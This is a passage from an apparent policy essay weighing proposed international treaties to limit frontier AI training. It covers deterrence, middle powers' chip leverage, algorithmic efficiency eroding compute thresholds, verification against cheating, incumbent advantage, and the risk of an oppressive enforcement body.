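*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence would require each side to see the other's projects clearly and be able to damage them. Deterrence therefore still depends on verification, but by spies instead of inspectors, and spies can't ask for a second look when the evidence is ambiguous. Nuclear deterrence responds to an unmistakable attack, whereas AI deterrence would require a government to judge from outside whether a company's next model was going too far.

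*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it would slow both sides, but warns of military escalation. If laboratories became good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A government might then have to choose between bombing another nuclear power and doing nothing. Such threats may already restrain Washington and Beijing a little, but relying on them alone would be dangerous.

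### What middle powers could do

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Any lasting limit therefore has to include middle powers, although they can't impose one by themselves.

Ho and colleagues mention two forms of cooperation that could suit states other than the two leaders in AI. Like-minded states could form a "governance club" with common rules, which would be quicker than waiting for everyone but might make it harder to bring in others later. States could also develop advanced AI together as a neutral group, so that falling behind in the race between the two leaders would matter less. This second option would be very expensive and would add another frontier developer.

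Some middle powers, including the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, have influence through the chip supply chain. South Korea is home to two of the three makers of the memory that AI chips need. Together these countries could in theory refuse to supply anyone who rejected inspections. AI chips last only a few years, so a refusal would hurt before long. But it would hurt American companies most, and South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence.

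A US-led project is easier to imagine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. The allies would gain some say over American AI, but China would be excluded and have strong reason to keep racing. Middle powers could probably do more for an American-Chinese agreement by hosting the neutral data centre needed to re-run samples, or by supplying inspectors both sides could accept.

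### Better algorithms would wear the limits down

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. At the highest rate, the same drop would take about 13 months. At 10²² operations, someone could train the model in 18 days on 16 undeclared chips.

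The usual response is to lower the threshold regularly. An earlier proposal would have states meet every year to do so. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the threshold immediately for 30 days while the council decided. But the threshold can't fall so far that it covers home computers, so their proposed treaty also restricts research.

Proponents think monitoring AI researchers is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they worked and notice if many disappeared into a secret project. But a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to find, and a single discovery can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by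 a factor of about seven.

Barnett, who also helped to draft the treaty, sees a greater threat in models that can do AI research themselves. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run, so limits on training would not restrict its use once it exists. Inspectors would have to monitor what people used models for. In 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were good enough at research to require this. Since then AI has done a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so a treaty signed now might already need this more intrusive monitoring.

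### Closed states might cheat

Many critics expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. Scher and colleagues assume that neither side will trust the other, and they expect China, too, to suspect the United States of hiding chips. Closed states' promises are harder to check than those of open states, whether or not closed states are less honest.

Whistleblowing, the verification layer that is readiest today, would reveal more about the United States than about China. An American engineer who found a secret data centre could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who reported one would take a far greater risk, even though the proposed treaty promises asylum and forbids reprisals. Beijing might also see a foreign body's offer of asylum to Chinese scientists as a way of recruiting defectors.

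Registering China's chips would also be awkward, because Chinese companies would have to declare those they had obtained in breach of American export controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. Few companies would declare such chips unless the United States promised not to punish them or their suppliers. An amnesty would do the United States little harm compared with leaving up to a million chips off the register.

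Distrust of China supports a treaty with good inspections at least as much as it supports having no treaty, because without a treaty China is free to build whatever it likes. Distrust is a much stronger argument against signing before the inspections work, because the United States would then give up its lead in exchange for a promise it couldn't verify.

### Limits could protect today's leaders

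A freeze would keep everyone roughly where they were when it began. OpenAI and Google could keep selling their existing models, and a newcomer could not legally train anything as good. Governments without a frontier laboratory would never be allowed to have one. The council could also refuse any transfer of chip-making machines between members, so China might have to stay behind in chips for as long as the treaty lasted.

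The limits Scher and colleagues propose would also require the leaders to give up a great deal. Companies could not train stronger models or greatly improve old ones, and their investors are paying for both. The leaders' advantage would shrink as other countries gained access to similar models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks.

The objection is stronger against milder schemes that let companies train large models under licence, because a firm with hundreds of lawyers can afford a long approval process better than a new one can. For governments, the closest comparison is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an unequal bargain that offers members nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues instead offer members monitored chips and protection from superintelligence. Governments that don't share their fear of superintelligence would mostly see the unequal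 terms.

### The enforcer could become oppressive

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a body that can locate every large group of chips, question scientists and authorise attacks would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But they argue that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

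The comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it. The draft's safeguards are also weak. Amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could change all other countries' obligations without their consent. The draft provides no independent court. Each government would set its own penalties for forbidden research, and an authoritarian government could accuse an inconvenient scientist of doing it. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad.

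*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that people could misuse methods for checking research. A register of AI scientists listing their jobs and contacts would be useful to a security service whatever happened to the treaty. A duty to monitor how people use models would be even more useful, because monitoring could include reading their prompts.

Baker and colleagues would spare most people from checks by inspecting only projects that use thousands of chips for months. They would also require several parties to approve any use of a device that can shut chips down. Such a treaty would affect a few dozen companies instead of every university with 17 good chips. But it would miss the smaller projects that better algorithms will make dangerous, so governments that want this lighter treaty have a reason to start before those projects can do much harm.
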